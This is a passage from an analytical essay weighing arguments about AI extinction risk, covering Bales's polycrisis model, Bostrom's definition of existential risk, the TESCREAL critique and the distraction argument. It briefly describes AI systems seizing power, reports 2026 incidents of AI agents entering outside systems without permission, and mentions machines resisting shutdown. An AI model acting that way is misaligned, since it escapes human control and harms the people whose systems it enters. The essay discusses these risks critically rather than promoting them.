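The slow scenarios could also lead to the sudden one, as the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales describes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He supposes that AI causes several separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and easier access to biological weapons. He also supposes that these harms interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

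Bales's argument depends mostly on how harms interact. His main explanation is that some harms leave a society less able to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Frequent emergencies use up money and attention, as COVID-19 did in Britain's health service. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. Rich people may also fail to act because they barely feel the damage. Someone who can pay for a private hospital worries less when a computer failure closes the public one, and someone in a gated community worries less about riots.

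If Bales is right about the rich, the early damage would fall mainly on people with less money, which would be one reason nobody stopped it. Richer people would then have a selfish reason to care who gets hurt first. Bales also notes that automation might especially hurt developing countries that rely on demand for their labour. This gives defenders a better argument than any claim about who would die first in a takeover, because it requires only that wealth protects people from ordinary harms, as it usually does.

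Bales sees three ways the combined harms could end in catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain lasting power over everyone else. People could hand so many decisions to AI that nobody was steering society any more. AI systems could also seize power more easily because society was already divided, badly informed and used to letting them run things. In this last case, the poor might suffer for years before the takeover, even if the takeover killed everyone.

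His account of these endings is speculative, as he says. He sets aside most ways AI might help, such as improving cyber defence or making governments more capable, because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. He doesn't estimate how likely that is. His model shows that unequal harm could contribute to a catastrophe, but a defender of the argument would need evidence from real societies to show that it probably would.

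### The break-ins of 2026

The only evidence from real events is slight, and it doesn't support the claim that losing control of AI would hurt the poor first. In 2026, AI agents entered outside systems without permission on several occasions. Those affected included Hugging Face, other technology firms and an Australian government portal, but no organizations of poor people or governments of poor countries.

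This pattern probably has more to do with where the agents were than with who is vulnerable. AI companies in rich countries were running the agents, which reached systems that those companies' work made relevant or accessible. The list of known victims may also leave out the people whom defenders of the argument are worried about. A large technology firm has specialists who look for intruders and lawyers who tell it when to report them, while a small ministry in a poor country might never notice an agent in its records.

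Damage to a system can also hurt people who don't own it. Poor people rely more on public services than rich people do, so a break-in that disabled a government website could hurt them most, even in a wealthy country. That doesn't mean this happened in Australia. To find out, investigators would have to establish which users were harmed and how badly, as well as whose computers the agents had entered.

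A handful of incidents, mostly involving agents from a few companies, is too little evidence to determine whom a much larger loss of control would harm. The incidents do disprove the claim that losing control of AI must always hurt the poor first. They provide no evidence about whether poorer places would recover more slowly, because the known victims were comparatively well equipped.

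## Whether concern about extinction is concern for everyone

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to have suffered less than anyone else. Defenders can therefore answer the critics without claiming that the poor would suffer first. Their universalist reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Extinction would kill every person alive.
2. Each of those deaths counts equally, whoever dies.
3. Preventing extinction therefore favours no group.

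The first premise is true by definition, but it limits the reply to disasters with no survivors. Few people would reject the second. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The essay starts from the idea that people matter equally whatever their race, gender or date of birth. The conclusion is about who would gain from preventing extinction, not why people want to prevent it or what they would sacrifice to do so.

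Émile Torres, who helped to invent the TESCREAL label, accepts part of this reply. In the Truthdig essay *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres distinguishes two meanings of "existential risk". The colloquial meaning is human extinction, which Torres thinks everyone should obviously care about, because they and their families would die. The "canonical" meaning is anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential. Torres takes that potential to be a future of posthumans spread across the universe, and sees no reason to care about it. Torres also thinks nobody has plausibly explained how AGI could kill everyone, so the disagreement with the defenders about literal extinction is mainly about how likely it is.

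### A danger that reaches the elite

In May 2023, AI executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Émile P. Torres responded that the elite cared about extinction because it "would directly affect" them, while "sub-extinction" risks that harm marginalized people "don't get signatures like this" (HOLO, *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter*, 2023). Kate Crawford had made a similar conjecture about affluent white men in 2016.

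Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that the signatories also included academics, philanthropists and people from civil society, many of whom do not share the executives' potential self-interest. This is a good answer to the claim that the statement was a commercial manoeuvre, but it doesn't answer Torres, because these signatories also want to survive.

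A simpler explanation for the signatures is that signing required little of people. Signatories had to agree with one sentence, whereas people who sign a petition against facial recognition in policing are calling for a law that would cost some companies money. The statement also mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, which most of humanity might survive, so its signatories were not thinking only of dangers that would kill everyone.

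Even if Torres is right about the motive, people acting in their own interest can still protect others. In the summer of 1858, the Thames smelled so strongly of sewage that members of Parliament could hardly bear to use their own building, and within weeks they voted to pay for new sewers. They had not done so when cholera killed more than 20,000 Londoners over the previous ten years. The sewers eventually protected rich and poor alike. But when cholera came back in 1866, it killed more than 5,000 people, mostly in the East End, a poor district that engineers had not yet fully connected to the new sewers.

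Preventing extinction would benefit everyone even if the motive were selfish, but motives help predict what people will do when their interests and other people's diverge. How those who fear extinction respond to disasters that would spare them is therefore relevant evidence. Some have a good record. The Effective Altruism Forum essay mentions Giving What We Can, a movement whose members had donated over $240 million, mainly to charities working in lower-income countries. Some of its early members, such as the philosopher Nick Beckstead, went on to write about extinction. Their record isn't evidence about the executives who signed, so Torres's explanation may fit some signatories much better than others.

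Torres also argued that marginalized groups lose either way. If AGI kills everyone, they die too, and if resources go into preventing hypothetical disasters, they remain neglected. The first loss is far greater, because neglected people can still organise, vote and raise children. The argument therefore works only if extinction is so unlikely that preventing it isn't worth the neglect.

Defenders often respond that even a small chance of extinction is worth taking seriously. Torres compares this to "Pascal's mugging", in which a mugger demands $5 and threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe if he doesn't get it. The comparison is fair when someone multiplies a tiny probability by an astronomical number of future lives, but much less so when they count only people alive today. Among 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths,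 which is serious, but taking it seriously doesn't require giving in to every absurd threat.

### Deaths and lost futures

The universalist reply is based on the number of deaths, but the best-known definition of existential risk is not. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global, and either *terminal* or *endurable*, meaning that people could recover or cope. An existential risk is global and terminal. It would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

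On this scale the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS were all endurable. Bostrom wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole they were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He added that an endurable disaster could still be extremely serious. He also wrote that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk. By his definition, this would be true even if the war killed over 2 billion people, as Lili Xia's team later estimated it could, provided the survivors eventually rebuilt.

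In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why recovery matters so much to him. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit saw a far bigger one between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild a civilization that might last another billion years.

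Parfit's answer does not follow from the number of deaths alone. In a world of 8 billion people, the war that kills 99 per cent would kill 7.92 billion, so killing everyone would cause only about 1 per cent more deaths. Nearly all of the difference Parfit saw comes from future people who would never exist.

Bostrom calculated how many future lives could be at stake. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lived for about a century, there would be 10 million billion future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation, or 80 if only people alive today count.

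A defender can reasonably care about future people. The Effective Altruism Forum essay describes a case in which everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. Nobody would die early, yet it would seem tragic that no one would be left to enjoy music or laugh at a joke. Many people will agree, but this argument is separate from the universalist reply because it doesn't depend on anyone being killed.

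Counting future lives can lead to unequal priorities among the living, although it doesn't in itself favour any group, since it makes rich and poor alike a tiny part of the total. Beckstead wrote in his doctoral thesis that, all else being equal, saving a life in a rich country could plausibly be more important than saving one in a poor country because of the effects on future generations. Torres claimed that such statements could support white supremacy. The forum essay replies that Beckstead gives every life the same intrinsic value, and that all else is not equal, since donations go further in poor countries. It adds that he gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while earning about $20,000 a year as a student. This is a good defence of Beckstead, but on his premises, saving a poor woman's life could still be a lower priority than saving a rich woman's, even though both lives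 have the same value, because the rich woman might have more influence on the future.

Defenders are right that excluding a disaster from a definition is different from not caring about it. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an earlier essay by Torres, begins with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, saying that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario". The forum essay replies that calling one crime a genocide and another a murder does not mean favouring murder. It also gives the context for a line Torres quoted from Bostrom, who called a recoverable disaster "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In his next sentence, Bostrom suggested that perhaps we should simply view both recoverable and existential disasters as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

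A definition can still influence what people work on. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace the field's priorities to what they call the "Techno-Utopian Approach", which combines three beliefs. *Transhumanism* values the creation of beings beyond present-day humans. *Total utilitarianism* aims for the greatest sum of well-being, however many people share it. *Strong longtermism* holds that in some situations we should choose whatever is best for the far future.

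These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe includes permanently failing to reach "technological maturity", which means close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would put a billion years of fair, sustainable living without much new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which most people would find very strange.

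Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold the three beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 who replied were men. Neither survey measured what most of the world wants from the far future, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view can be true. They object to letting a small group with rich donors and access to governments decide which risks to take on everyone's behalf, and this objection would apply even if a catastrophe killed rich and poor people at the same rate.

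The way people choose to prevent extinction could also harm some groups much more than others. According to Truthdig, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, was asked how many people could die to prevent AGI. He replied that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population", so that there would still be a chance of "reaching the stars someday". He was stating a limit, not recommending a war. But a disaster within that limit could kill nearly everyone alive, and people without shelter or stored food would probably die soonest. Someone who counted only living people would accept a plan that killed 99 per cent of them only if extinction were otherwise more than 99 per cent likely, while someone who counted Bostrom's future lives could accept it at a much lower probability.

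Defenders can avoid much of this by talking only about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" in the AI debate should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, because most of the debate is about that. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how disasters happen separately from which futures are good, and they expect wide agreement that extinction is bad. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births.

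| Outcome | Existential on Bostrom's definition? | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes |
| 99 per cent of people die, and the survivors rebuild | No | No |
| Nobody dies early, but technology never advances much further | Yes | No |
| A worldwide dictatorship permanently ruins humanity's prospects | Yes | No |

Limiting existential risk to extinction removes the lost utopia from the definition, but it also leaves out permanent dictatorship, which critics of concentrated power have as much reason to fear as anyone. Defenders who adopt this narrower meaning could also no longer use some of the estimates they like to cite. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction. Anyone who quotes Ord's estimate to support the universalist reply, that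 extinction threatens everyone, makes the same mistake.

Changing the definition doesn't make it cover disasters that some people survive, as the second row shows. A defender who wants to show concern for everyone still has to say how much it would matter if 7 billion people died and a billion lived.

### Worlds that have already ended

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask of the literature on extinction and global catastrophe "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory*, quotes one answer from the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured what many other people dread most about climate change, including collapsing ecosystems, forced relocation and the disintegration of cultures. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, an essay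 by a member of the climate justice movement, similarly describes family and colleagues who grew up out of "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds". Whyte and the essayist are writing about the climate, but their objection applies to anyone who describes the end of a world as unprecedented.

In 2002 Bostrom classed genocide as a *local terminal* risk, and gave the annihilation of several "Indian nations" as his example. Schuster and Woods argue that this sets the threshold for an existential risk too high. People who commit genocide want to eliminate a way of being human forever, and doing so could itself count as permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Bostrom could reply that losing one people does not curtail that potential drastically enough, but he would then have to explain how much of it lies in one people's language, laws and knowledge, and who is entitled to judge.

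Schuster and Woods also dispute Bostrom's claim that scholars have neglected human extinction. In 2013 Bostrom reported that an academic database held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods searched in March 2020, they found 2,103 on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. The genocide research contains a great deal about how people come to destroy one another, which anyone worried about engineered pandemics or nuclear war ought to know. It can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to kill everybody.

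Counting every death equally misses part of what a people can lose. Suppose one flood kills 2,000 people scattered across a country of 80 million, and another kills all 2,000 members of an island people. The second flood also ends the islanders' language and whatever people knew only in that language.

In 1918, a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, which New Zealand then governed, and officials let people ashore without quarantine. Roughly a fifth of the population died. The governor of nearby American Samoa kept infected ships away, and his territory recorded no deaths from the pandemic. Bostrom remarked in 2013 that the influenza pandemic, the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on a graph of world population. His point was that extinction would be much worse, but a Samoan reader could fairly object that world population is the wrong measure.

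According to Cremer and Kemp, Ord treats a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe but doesn't explain why humanity needs farming to fulfill its potential. Some peoples live largely by hunting and gathering today. If only they survived a disaster, the deaths of everyone else would be horrifying, but it would be odd to call the survivors' way of life the ruin of humanity.

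Defenders reply that extinction would also kill the peoples who survived colonization. The Potawatomi, for example, still have their own governments, and some of them are working to revive their language, all of which would end if everyone died. Surviving one catastrophe does not protect a people from the next, and those who have come close to destruction may have more reason than most to fear it.

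Critics answer that concern about extinction includes Indigenous peoples only as additional victims. Schuster and Woods quote the philosopher Theodor Adorno's warning that "humanity" can become "the most general and empty form of privilege" when people invoke it instead of dealing with particular injustices. An Indigenous nation gains little from hearing that a government wants to save everyone if that government ignores its land claims. By their account, Whyte also thinks that treating the present danger as unprecedented diminishes what Indigenous communities know about survival. That knowledge would be useless after extinction, but until then, people who have dealt with colonial governments may be good judges of powerful outsiders who promise to act for everyone's benefit.

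This answer leaves the universalist reply true but incomplete, and its defenders can improve it by choosing better reasons for their concern. Besides his calculation about future lives, Bostrom argues that if committing a small genocide is wrong, and committing a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too. Nobody who relies on this argument can dismiss genocides as ripples, because it assumes that they are wrong in themselves. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a shared project that includes "the particular cultural traditions to which we belong". Adams's view provides a reason to prevent extinction that is also a reason to protect a small people from destruction.

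### Losing alike and losing more

The universalist reply is that everyone would lose alike, while the unequal-burden argument is that some people would lose more. Both can be true, but only if the universalist reply is about extinction and the unequal-burden argument is about catastrophes that many people survive.

People can easily confuse the claim that AI could kill everyone with the claim that disasters hit the poor hardest. A cleaner in Nairobi might ask a campaigner why she should care about superintelligence. He tells her that disasters kill the poor at higher rates, and cites influenza. When she points out that he had been talking about a machine that kills everyone, he replies that this proves his concern is impartial. He has used evidence about a survivable disease to support a worry about extinction. Whether AI could kill everyone and whether a pandemic would be unequal are separate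 questions that need separate evidence.

Cremer and Kemp would object to separating extinction from lesser catastrophes, because they think nobody understands societies well enough to say which catastrophes could lead to extinction. They also think the attempt draws attention away from disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people but not everyone. They are probably right that the causes are hard to separate, because harms can combine in the way Adam Bales describes, and some precautions would reduce both dangers. But defenders of the distinction can separate the outcomes without knowing which disasters would lead to which outcome. They need only say whether the future they are describing has survivors, and how likely they think that future is.

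The argument that extinction threatens everyone and the argument that a catastrophe would fall hardest on the poor support each other fairly well, if people who worry about extinction also work to prevent catastrophes that people could survive. A poor person has as much reason as a rich one to want to prevent extinction, and usually more reason to want to prevent a catastrophe that people could survive. Working on both also gives defenders of the first argument an answer to Torres's complaint about "sub-extinction" risks.

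The combination is much less convincing from someone who worries mainly about 10 million billion future lives. On that view, the deaths of a billion poor people would matter mostly for their effect on humanity's recovery, so presenting those people as the reason for the concern would be misleading.

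## Whether the origins of the worry count against it

A critic can agree that extinction would be bad for everyone and still distrust the people who predict it. One reason critics give is that the fear of AI developed among people whose ideas descend from eugenics, the project of improving humanity by influencing who has children. As defenders reply, this doesn't make the fear false, but it can still affect how much the public should trust the people who hold it.

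### What the TESCREAL critique claims

Gebru and Torres made the historical case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the journal First Monday published in April 2024. Their acronym stands for seven movements. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, defines them roughly as follows. (Brennan opposes the label, and wrote in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.)

| Movement | Central idea |
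|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely |
| Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and create "posthuman" minds very different from ours |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | A community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better |
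| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

The link to eugenics is mainly through transhumanism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and treats the next three movements as variations on it. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the term in a 1957 essay and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

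According to Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments and campaigners tried to change whole populations over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. The second relies on genetic technology and usually leaves the choice to parents. Transhumanists, who want to enhance people by technical means, belong to the second wave.

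Put as steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The seven movements grew out of twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and America.
2. These movements supply much of the motive for building AGI, and the eugenicists' racism, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread among the people building it.
3. Those attitudes lead to systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

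This is mainly an argument against the race to build AGI. To use it against the fear of extinction, a critic has to add that the fear comes from the same movements and that the public should therefore discount it.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history. They argue in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that a system with undefined uses can't be properly tested, whereas engineers can test one with a specific application against a standard. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead. So they too think AGI is unsafe, and their recommendation is closer to what campaigners for a halt want than to anything OpenAI is doing.

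### Objections to the history

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* disputes the first step. It traces effective altruism to the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and its ideas more broadly to Peter Singer, and denies that any of them is a eugenicist. It also mocks the assumption that a movement is eugenicist if it borrowed from people who borrowed from a eugenicist.

The point about chains is good. Marie Stopes, who opened Britain's first birth control clinic, supported eugenics, and hardly any feminists conclude from this that contraception is suspect. But Singer is a poor example of innocence, because he has argued that parents should in some cases be allowed to end the lives of severely disabled newborns, a view many disability activists consider eugenic.

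Some links are more direct than a shared ancestor in Huxley, and they show that ideas about breeding for intelligence were present when the study of existential risk began. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures among the possible dangers, meaning that less intellectually gifted people might have more children until humanity became less intelligent. He thought this would happen too slowly to matter. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* considered how far parents could raise intelligence by selecting embryos.

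Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats the TESCREAL bundle as a single ideology. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of sick and starving people it could have saved. Gebru and Torres call both men TESCREALists. Brennan grants that the two share some assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. But many effective altruists fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman.

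Gebru and Torres can partly answer this. In a digest of their paper, Globaia notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the ideologies. But if so, it is harder to infer anything about a particular researcher from the history of these ideologies. The futurist David Wood makes a similar objection in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*. He writes that anyone hostile to a movement can find a member who has said something despicable and lazily attribute it to everyone else.

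The historical evidence is therefore fairly strong for transhumanism and some founders of the field, but weak for effective altruism as a whole. Even if that evidence were perfect, it would not settle what the history implies about AI.

### When origins matter

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also worked out how to measure correlation. Another eugenicist, Ronald Fisher, developed the randomized experiment. Researchers who measure racial bias in software use statistics that these two men helped to invent. This doesn't make their results less reliable, because anyone can check the mathematics without trusting either man.

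The origins of a claim matter more when people can't check it for themselves. Philosophers call arguments that challenge a belief by its origins *debunking arguments*, and Guy Kahane gave their general form in a 2011 article on evolution and morality. The first premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief, and the second is that this process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't respond to whether the belief is true. If both premises hold and the person has no other grounds, the belief is unjustified. For example, if a stopped clock is someone's only reason to think it is three o'clock, the belief is unjustified, though it may be true.

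To debunk the fear of AI, a critic has to show that some process would have produced it whether or not the danger was real. Tracing the fear to eugenics isn't enough by itself. A better candidate for such a process is the habit of ranking minds on a single scale and expecting those at the top to rule. Whatever the evidence showed, people with that habit might expect a superhuman machine to take over.

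Torres also offers a religious explanation, which Brennan quotes: atheists whose lives lacked meaning invented a faith in which people build their own heaven. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it.

Either process may have influenced some believers, but nobody has measured how much. Torres was once a longtermist philosopher who found the arguments for an AI apocalypse somewhat convincing, but later stopped believing them, which suggests that the tradition doesn't determine what its members think.

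Torres changed sides because of the arguments themselves as well as their origins. Torres's 2023 Truthdig essay on AGI and the survival of the species describes scenarios that Torres considers absurd, such as Bostrom's mosquito-like robots and Yudkowsky's artificial bacteria that wait in everyone's bloodstream and kill on cue. Defenders can reply that a far superior intelligence would have technology that looks like magic to us. Torres answers that if such a machine is beyond our understanding, we can't infer that it would kill us.

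This objection deserves an answer on its merits, and the usual answer is an analogy with chess. A beginner can't predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win. The beginner can do this because they know the rules and know that the champion wants to win. With AGI, defenders have to argue separately for the machine's goals and its chances of success, and eugenics has no bearing on whether those arguments are sound.

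### What a tainted warning is worth

Suppose someone thinks a new technology has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and then hears a group of worriers warn about it. If that estimate is right, 50 of every 1,000 such technologies are dangerous and 950 are safe. Suppose also that the worriers would warn about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. How much their warning should raise the estimate then depends on how often they would also warn about safe ones.

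| Chance that they warn about a safe technology | Correct warnings | False alarms | Chance of danger, given a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| 30% | 45 | 285 | about 13.6% |

In the top row, the worriers warn equally often whether or not the danger is real, so a warning leaves the listener's confidence that it is real at 5 per cent. In the bottom row, a warning nearly triples that confidence, although warnings are still wrong far more often than right because safe technologies are so common.

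A successful debunking argument moves the listener from the bottom row to the top, removing the support the warning seemed to give without pushing belief below where it started. For a warning to count *against* the danger, the group would have to warn more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones. If it warned about 30 per cent of the dangerous ones and 90 per cent of the safe ones, a warning should reduce belief to about 1.7 per cent.

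A company might advertise an imaginary danger to impress investors and hide a real one that could close it down. Critics who call the warnings marketing suspect something like this. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, and that the most worried people often resign in order to speak. Robert O'Callahan left Google rather than keep working on chips that would make AI faster and cheaper. This is good evidence against the marketing theory for people who resign, since they give up a salary to issue their warning. It is weaker evidence for executives, who might discourage staff from talking because they want to control the message themselves.

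The starting figure of 5 per cent is also open to dispute. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he suggests a comparison with commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. A 5 per cent chance would be 500,000 times higher. If he is right, a listener who ignores the warning entirely and so stays at 5 per cent still has plenty of reason to act.

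But a critic can ask where the 5 per cent came from. Most people first heard of the danger from films, newspapers and the worriers. If they took their starting figure from the group they now distrust, they should reduce that figure too. Price dismisses the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This partly overlooks the problem, since those claims come from people whose reliability is in question.

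### Support from outside the tradition

The fear of machines taking control is older than most of the movements in the bundle. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Transhumanism became a movement only in the late 1980s, and effective altruism came later. A process peculiar to those movements therefore can't explain how the idea arose, though it may explain why so many people in Silicon Valley now believe it.

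Price names Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, as a worried scientist nobody could call fringe. Torres regrets that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, have "jumped on the 'AI doomer' bandwagon". But people who join late, after long careers elsewhere, are useful witnesses because they formed their judgement outside the tradition. The same is true of the African researchers who share the worry.

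Warnings from several groups are more useful when the groups reach their views independently. Suppose a second group is as reliable as the one in the bottom row of the table and reaches its view separately. Hearing its warning as well as the first should raise a listener's confidence from 13.6 per cent to about 32 per cent. If the second group only repeats what it heard from the first, confidence should stay at 13.6 per cent.

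Hinton, Bengio and the Africans fall between these cases. They mostly use arguments that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their colleagues developed, including the argument that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off. But an expert who examines an argument and accepts it is doing more than repeating it, and could have rejected it, as others have. Price acknowledges that major figures disagree. The number of worried experts therefore shows that the fear doesn't depend on transhumanism, but not how likely the danger is. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence on one narrow point, that AI agents can act outside their makers' control, because they happened regardless of where the worry came from.

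### Attacks on the critics' motives

If the worry about AI can't be refuted by pointing to where it came from, neither can criticism of it. Defenders of the worry have not always followed this rule. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) set out to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of people who doubt the danger, and sort their doubts by the type of mistaken thinking involved. Later in the same survey they take a better approach, writing that they can't in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive.

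Brennan calls TESCREALism a "personal issue" for Torres, who left longtermism after deciding it was deeply harmful. That could mean Torres has a grudge or knows the movement from the inside, and a reader can't tell which from the departure alone. Brennan also concludes that Torres's critique comes from a complete rejection of technological progress, which would leave premature babies without incubators. That would be a serious objection to Torres's vision of the future, but it has no bearing on whether Huxley was a eugenicist or whether anyone can test AGI for safety.

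*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method to the critics themselves, tracing them back to a four-century "counterrevolution within the arts" in defence of charismatic authority. A commenter asked whether it was satire and said it read better that way. Whether or not it is satire, the post shows how easily a writer can trace almost any group to an embarrassing ancestor.

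Opponents of regulation also dismiss worries about AI because of where they come from. In September 2026 the New York Post warned that some people who wanted to slow AI down, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had connections to effective altruism. According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Donald Trump wrote that people who fear AI are "the same people" who warned about climate change. He predicted that the public would learn they were working for others who don't have the country's interests at heart. By this reasoning the public should also ignore climate scientists, as well as Gebru and Torres, who don't want anyone to build AGI. Critics who care about marginalized people have good reason to avoid an argument that can so easily be used against them.

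Price's rule for assessing warnings is fairer. He would ignore attacks on the character and motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the attacks bear on their credibility, so he objects to a 2023 editorial in Nature that compared talk of AI doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand". His exception should apply to both sides. Torres's feelings about longtermism don't affect the claim about Huxley's presidency, because a reader can check it in an archive. They matter more when Torres judges how widespread discriminatory attitudes are among people who build AI, because the reader has to rely partly on Torres's judgement.

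### What the origins reply leaves standing

In a 2019 paper on genealogy, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that tracing an idea's origins can cast doubt on its truth and can also show what effects it has and who benefits from it. A critic can ask what effects the fear of AI has, and who benefits from it, while accepting that the danger may be real.

The origins of a worry can explain which dangers get studied, as Cremer and Kemp argue. Brennan thinks Torres and longtermists really disagree about facts. If longtermists shared Torres's low estimate of the danger from AI, Brennan suggests, they would still care more about climate change than most people do, because Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan is probably right, but people also need money and colleagues to investigate the facts, and their philosophy affects which facts they investigate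 first.

Funding can make a consensus look stronger than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 AI researchers think extinction is a serious danger, and a donor who agrees pays those 20 to work on it full time. A journalist who surveys specialists in AI risk will then find that all of them are worried, although the donor has only changed who counts as a specialist. Brennan says that large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy support charities for people alive today as well as work on the distant future. That answers the accusation that these funders neglect people today, but not the selection problem, which would arise even if the donor were generous and the 20 researchers were right.

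The history matters most for deciding whom to trust with AI. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026). Torres told the same outlet that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company". Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* describes rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as ubiquitous among both the people building AI and the people warning about it.

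People who feared AGI, or learned about it from those who did, went on to found companies that are racing to build it. This counts against the idea that people who understand the danger will hold back, but it doesn't make their fear false. Some of them may have sincerely believed that they would be more careful than anyone else. A voter could believe all their warnings and still oppose letting them supervise themselves.

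## Whether talk of catastrophe takes attention and money from present harms

The distraction argument is that warnings about AI catastrophe take attention, money and lawmakers' time from the people AI is already harming. Someone can believe every warning and still make this objection. Evidence for or against it has to match the particular claim, because public concern, donors' spending and government action can move in different directions.

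### The argument and its premises

In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker told The Atlantic that people were using a "ghost story" to "hijack attention" from the problem that regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit AI systems, said science fiction was distracting people from problems they could start working on that day. In October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources as well as legislators' attention. Evidence about grants could therefore refute Buolamwini's claim about resources without affecting Whittaker's claim about regulation.

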